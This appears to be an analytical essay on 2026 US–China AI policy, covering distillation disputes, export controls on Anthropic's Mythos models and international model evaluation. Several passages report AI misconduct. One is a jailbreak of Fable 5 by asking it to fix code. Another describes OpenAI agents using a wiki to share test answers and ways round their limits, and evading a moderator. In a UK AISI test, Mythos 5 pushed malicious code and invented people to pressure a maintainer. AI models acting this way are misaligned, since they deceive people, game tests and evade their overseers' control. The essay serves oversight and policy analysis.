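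The ministry's two defences are in tension, because whether copying is normal matters only if the Chinese companies copied American models, and in that case the accusation is not groundless. The claim that everyone distils also does not address the allegations about fake accounts. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the news agency.

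### Pressure on American users

While the security agencies were trying to stop Chinese companies from using American models, Congress was investigating American companies that used Chinese ones. In April 2026 the two House committees wrote to Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and to Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor has its own agent based on Moonshot's Kimi. The committees examined where the models came from, how their developers had trained them and whether distillation was involved, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). A congressional committee cannot order a company to drop a supplier, but an investigation puts pressure on the company to do so.

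Kimi K3 increased the pressure in July. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the model's release had revived a push for restrictions inside the administration. Citing unnamed sources, it described four measures that officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List.
- The NSA and the White House's cyber office could publish a warning about those developers.
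- The president could order American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach.
- Commerce could use its powers over technology supply chains, the same kind of powers it had used against Kaspersky, to restrict Chinese open models.

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation had stopped all four. Some of those officials had since left, and Kimi K3 gave supporters of restrictions a new argument.

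Adding a developer to the Entity List might do less than supporters hope. One of Axios's sources said a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but Americans could still download GLM models from Z.ai, which was already on the list under its older name, Zhipu. The list mainly controls what others may supply to a company, not what the company publishes. A listing could still deter cautious customers and make it harder for a developer to obtain chips.

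On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. Cotton (2026) warned that the models might contain backdoors and that auditing gave only limited assurance. His concern was plausible, since defence contractors used Cursor, but he gave no example of a backdoor. He also wanted the ban to help American suppliers, writing that it would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives".

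In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. A Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), described this as a way to discourage their use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Customers could benefit from knowing which model handles their messages, but a notice that gave only the model's nationality would mislead them about Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American servers. Requiring every company to name its model and say where it runs would inform customers better, though it would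 do less to shame companies that use Chinese AI.

The House committees published their findings on 20 November. They compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers had bought and Congress had to set aside $5 billion to remove. An AI model is quicker to replace than a mast but harder to trace. As evidence of a Chinese industrial policy, the committees cited a call by China's State Council for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and a description by researchers at a state academy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This evidence supports the committees' warning about dependence better than a fear of hidden code. The committees also added a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately comment, Smalley reported.

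### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

Private companies in the United States could still use Chinese open-weight models at the start of December. The restrictions in force covered government use, and the wider measures remained proposals.

| Measure | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek products from civilian agencies | In force since July 2026 |
| Ban on contractors' use of DeepSeek in defence work | In force by July 2026 |
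| Government-wide contractor ban covering more Chinese models | Cotton proposed it in July 2026 |
| Entity List action over distillation | None by mid-October 2026 |
| Bill to promote American open models | Congress advanced it in September 2026 |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Officials were discussing it in November 2026 |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described the emerging approach as a mix of technical defences, procurement bans and support for American competitors. An Axios source had predicted in July that this kind of pressure would be "slower and more durable" than a ban. Such measures are also easier to enforce than a ban on files that anyone can download.

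Commentators disagreed about what should come next. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed testing all models for risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and admitting to the market any model that passes, whatever its origin. This would treat unsafe American and Chinese models alike. It would not address dependence on a Chinese supplier, and the government would still struggle to keep models that failed off people's computers.

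### Who gains and who loses

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to gain from these measures, because less distillation would make it harder for competitors to catch up, and limits on Chinese models would remove some of their cheapest competition. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An Axios source said these developers or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models.

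Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the first list of signatories to the letter. OpenAI and Amazon signed later, and the letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI had urged the government in March 2025 to restrict Chinese models, so either it had changed its mind or it distinguished between open models in general and Chinese ones. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) openly questioned whether the companies were sincere.

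Like Anthropic, the letter's first supporters had a commercial stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models, Dell sells servers, and Hugging Face distributes the weights. These interests do not make the supporters' argument about distillation wrong or Anthropic's account records false.

Start-ups that build on cheap Chinese weights would lose most from a ban. The House committees themselves found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. A start-up would have to pay more for a closed model, accept a weaker American one or spend months rebuilding its product. Even disclosure or liability rules would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and security audits. American developers of open models might win some of these customers, but they would also suffer if Congress restricted all downloadable weights.

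The effects on security researchers are mixed. Better information about fraudulent accounts would help those who defend AI services. But researchers need to download Chinese models to look for hidden behaviour, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek's R1, and a broad ban without an exemption would make that harder. CrowdStrike was among the first to sign the letter against sweeping restrictions. If companies follow the September advice, it would also cause problems for researchers who study American models, because safety tests often involve thousands of similar requests from a new account, which can look much like distillation. A researcher who received secretly altered answers could publish wrong results without knowing it.

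## Who can check an American frontier agent

Foreign governments that study closed American models have the same problem as those researchers, because they see only what the developer's servers send back. This matters most for Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A foreign government may want to use such a model, and may also fear that someone will use it to attack the country's networks, and in both cases it has to decide whose account of the model to believe.

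### Who could test Mythos

Anthropic gave selected institutions early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding vulnerabilities before attackers do. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries eventually took part, including some in Japan and South Korea. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

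Using a model is not the same as evaluating it. A power company that points Mythos at its own software learns whether the model finds flaws there. An evaluator has to run it on the same tasks as other models, preferably with the filters off, and keep a full record of what it did. Anthropic and UK AISI have described access of this kind for only two government bodies:

| Body | Access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
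|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Tested Fable's original safeguards and the stronger ones of late June |
| UK AISI (Britain) | Tested Fable's safeguards before launch; ran Mythos 5 with its cyber filters off in July |
| ENISA (European Union) | Was negotiating for access to Mythos in early June |
| Chinese authorities | None; Anthropic bars users in China |

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That is the company's summary of a favourable test by its own government, and a foreign reader would learn more from CAISI's results.

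It is unclear whether ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, had access to the model before the June order. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes ENISA as still in talks with Anthropic days before the order, but also lists it among the bodies that lost access. Neither account includes an EU evaluation of the model.

### The export controls of June 2026

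On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

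The letter did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating an attack on one of them.

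Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

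A bypass that worked on routine requests might also have worked on dangerous ones, and testing that takes time, so the government had some reason to act before anyone had settled the question. But that was a reason to pause Fable for everyone, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can. A restriction by nationality did not fit the stated danger. It makes more sense if the government mainly feared foreign states, or if officials used export controls because they were the quickest legal tool available.

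On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working with the government on their access.

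According to *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks in the models, work closely with the government on standards and release plans for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

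Anthropic also offered American agencies, but not other governments, earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to help test them and computing power for the work. American officials therefore learned more about future Claude models from the episode, while foreign officials learned mainly that they could lose access overnight.

### What foreign customers concluded

Earlier warnings about dependence had mostly concerned Chinese suppliers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict access to a particular model by nationality. The order made no exception for allies. The Next Web reported that the British government asked for one and was told there was "zero chance". As worded, the order would have covered the British officials who had just helped to test Fable's safeguards.

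The European Commission raised the matter with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He accepted that the models raised serious security concerns but objected to how the restrictions treated partners. China Daily (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called for quick action to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology.

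*Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced on 16 June that the country would adopt a model based on technology from Mistral, a French company. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the order showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it relies too heavily on particular models. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that some commentators in India proposed a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees a year and others recommended open or Chinese models. The founder of Upstage, a South Korean AI company, called for as much self-reliance as possible. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence, which would give it a second supplier that is also subject to the American government.

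Chinese developers saw an opportunity. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order, as it released GLM-5.2, and the company wrote that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people". Gordon also reported that Chinese models had taken the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. The order came late on the Friday of the week the ranking covered, so the ranking mostly reflects earlier demand. Price is a more likely cause, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50, about 14 times as much.

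Most of these reactions date from the first week and do not show that many customers switched. A national model or downloaded weights would protect a country against another sudden cut-off. But its government could not use either to find out what Mythos can do, and giving up American models may make that harder to find out.

### How Chinese security officials use Western evidence

On 13 September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risks in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much faster to find vulnerabilities and develop malicious software. He said this seriously endangered China's critical infrastructure, but did not claim that anyone had used either model against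 China.

China has no authorised access to Mythos, but Chen's claim about its abilities agrees with published Western evidence. UK AISI had reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks with Mythos Preview, and had found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) also reports that a small team in California said it had used AI to build a program that could spread through millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app.

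Chen chose his examples more selectively. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, pointed out that Chen did not discuss China's own use of AI in hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Chen also put threats to China's political system first among his six risks, criticised foreign export controls and closed models, and presented China as the more open alternative. Chen's article combines a well-supported warning about hacking with an argument for Chinese technology.

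Four days later his ministry warned about AI agents from OpenAI that had taken over a German website. The site, DseWiki, was a little-used wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. Willison's timeline begins on 24 May, when agents started posting lists of links there. From 16 June they made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute:

13,000 / (7 × 24 × 60) ≈ 1.3.

The agents used the site to exchange answers to their test tasks and ways round the limits on their activity. When they detected that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, then resumed briefly in early July.

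Researchers Sydney Von Arx, of the safety organisation Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd discovered the edits in late August while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents, Reuters reported. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks without making it public, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The company told Reuters that it had acted in good faith, worked with outside experts and disclosed relevant incidents. Independent researchers soon found more sites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had posted messages or shared data, according to Fortune (2026).

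The ministry's account, in Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), is broadly accurate. Like the NVDB in its alert on Claude Code, the ministry did not credit the outsiders who made the discovery. It advised users to limit what agents may do, stop them when they act without authorisation and keep the records. This advice is sensible for agents from any country.

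The ministry also criticised the companies for not disclosing the incident promptly, and said similar activity had reappeared on another site within months. An early warning might have helped other website owners recognise the pattern, but stopping the agents would still have required OpenAI to control them better. The criticism of OpenAI is justified, although a government that publishes little about failures of its own country's agents is poorly placed to lecture others about openness.

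### The misconduct UK AISI reported in its own test

UK AISI itself disclosed a more uncomfortable incident. In late July 2026 it was comparing seven models on two simulated computer networks. It gave the models access to the real internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure their full capabilities. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

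UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said several cases had come close to causing it.

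The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. One of the 10 involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have involved Mythos 5:

Mythos 5: 9 / 43 runs ≈ 21%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 / 35 runs ≈ 3%.

The difference is less reliable than it looks. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also belonged to a single line of activity. UK AISI cautioned that it could not tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional exercise.

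The institute acknowledged its own mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access without live monitoring, and had not reconsidered that risk as models improved. In some runs, a faulty task description made it seem that no permitted solution existed. That error does not fully explain the misconduct, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

The report is more credible because publishing it went against UK AISI's interests. It exposed the institute's poor controls and the conduct of a model from a company in an allied country, and the institute depends on that company for special access. UK AISI's motives may not have been entirely selfless, since the software project's maintainer had seen some of the activity and GitHub, which hosted the project, would have to be told. Outsiders can also find such traces by themselves, as the discovery of the German wiki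 shows. But UK AISI published far more than outsiders could have reconstructed, including the number of runs and its own errors.

Anthropic has also disclosed four other testing incidents. It wrote that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The company searched 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as serious. Outsiders have to trust that search, particularly since a Claude model did much of the reviewing.

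### Whether rivals' warnings discourage disclosure

Candid organisations can look worse than secretive ones. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year, and one publishes nine of them while the other publishes one. To anyone counting published incidents, the candid developer will look nine times as dangerous. American and British organisations publish much more about their models' failures than Chinese developers do, so Chinese officials have more material to quote than Western officials do.

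So far there is little sign that this has silenced anyone. On 28 September, 11 days after the Chinese ministry's article about the wiki, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published a further investigation of its own incident. The wiki case also suggests that hiding an incident can give a rival more to criticise, since the ministry criticised both the agents and the silence.

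The pressure not to publish may be stronger inside companies, where withholding a report leaves no public trace. Governments also have other reasons for secrecy, such as the risk that a detailed report on a model's hacking skills can help hackers. Washington's reported halt to CAISI's capability reports could deprive foreign readers of more evidence than fear of Chinese propaganda would.

Developers would find it easier to keep disclosing serious incidents promptly if all of them had to report on the same terms. A company's report would then show that it had followed the rule, and readers would have less reason to measure danger by the number of reports. Governments would still need ways to detect companies that reported nothing.

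### The international network and its first guidance

The main forum for government testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. China is not one of its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

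NAAIMES members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Several of the document's rules would make a foreign result easier to trust. Evaluators should state what they want to measure before they begin, mark every model's answers by the same criteria, and compare automatic marking with human judgement on a sample. They may adapt their prompts to get the best from each model, but should record each change and its effect.

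These rules cover only part of what another government would want to know about Mythos. The document leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and guidance on interpreting results. Members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

Members have also tested models together. In July 2025 a joint exercise examined how to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. It was meant to improve testing methods, not to judge any country's products. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their joint assessment in July 2026 was of a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

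The network is not neutral. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions. Other members presumably promote their own interests too, and several have close security ties to the United States. Agreement among them would therefore reassure Japan or Canada more than China.

### What a shared protocol can verify

A shared protocol helps outsiders tell whether two results differ because of the models or because of the tests, but it has to be very specific. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes an agent's measured ability, so two laboratories using the same questions but different limits could reach different conclusions. The institute has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score can mislead unless someone has examined how the agent got it.

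Shared methods also spread mistakes. Suppose two institutes each fail to notice a dangerous ability 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it in only 1% of cases:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

If both institutes use the same flawed test, they will tend to fail together, and the chance of that stays close to 10%. Governments would learn most if they agreed on how to report and mark results but let each institute write some of its own tasks.

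Like test questions, jailbreaks are often better kept secret, because attackers could use them. Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but use "selective disclosure" for the dangerous details. Readers could then judge whether the test was well designed, but would have to trust the evaluator's account of what happened.

Anthropic has proposed a common scale for jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since it needed little more than a request to fix some code. With such a scale,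 Washington and its allies would have had something clearer to argue about in June, though the companies writing it may be influenced by their wish to keep selling.

### Testing by a third country

A government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing might prefer an evaluator in a third country. Singapore, for example, has an AI safety institute and has written guidance on testing whole AI systems. To test a closed American model such as Anthropic's, the evaluator would need the company's permission, which Anthropic could refuse or the US government could forbid it to grant. In 2020, a new American export rule had already threatened Britain's Huawei centre by restricting what Huawei could send the centre's inspectors.

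The evaluator would also have to know that it was testing the product customers use. The Huawei centre's comparison of builds has no equivalent for a hosted model, because the developer can alter the model or its filters at any time. Repeating secret questions through ordinary customer accounts would reveal some changes, but an agent might behave differently if it recognised the test. In a UK AISI experiment, an OpenClaw agent in a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and part of its research history.

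Testing at full strength would bring its own dangers. A neutral centre would have to run Mythos without its filters and keep it from attacking outsiders, which UK AISI failed to do in July. Foreign spies would also want access to the centre. A smaller country might reasonably decide to test only the public version, which it could do safely, and leave the unfiltered one to others. It could then check what customers are buying, but not what the developer or the American government can do with the model.

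### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials share some fears about AI. The day after Chen's article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a new version of its AI governance framework, which lists loss of control among the main risks. Before a meeting between presidents Trump and Xi in late September 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that both countries were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks. Ideas under discussion included shared safety evaluations and a system for the two countries to alert each other in a crisis.

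Rivalry makes both harder. Trump said the United States led China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. Sun said China worried that the other side would use "security" to hold back its technology. A shared evaluation of Mythos would require Washington to let Chinese experts examine a model that it had briefly withheld from the British.

An alert system would require less trust. If an American agent began attacking Chinese networks by accident, Washington could send China the agent's internet addresses and the time the attack began without revealing how the model worked. Chinese defenders could confirm the attack by checking their own records. They could not confirm that it was an accident, and a government might use the system to excuse a deliberate operation.

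The two governments could start shared evaluations with open-weight models, which both can download. American and Chinese testers could agree on a protocol, test Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss separately, and publish their results at the same time. Large differences would expose errors or bias on one side, and neither government would have to reveal a secret model. Each side could learn whether the other's testers report honestly when their work can be checked, but not whether they would be equally honest about Mythos.
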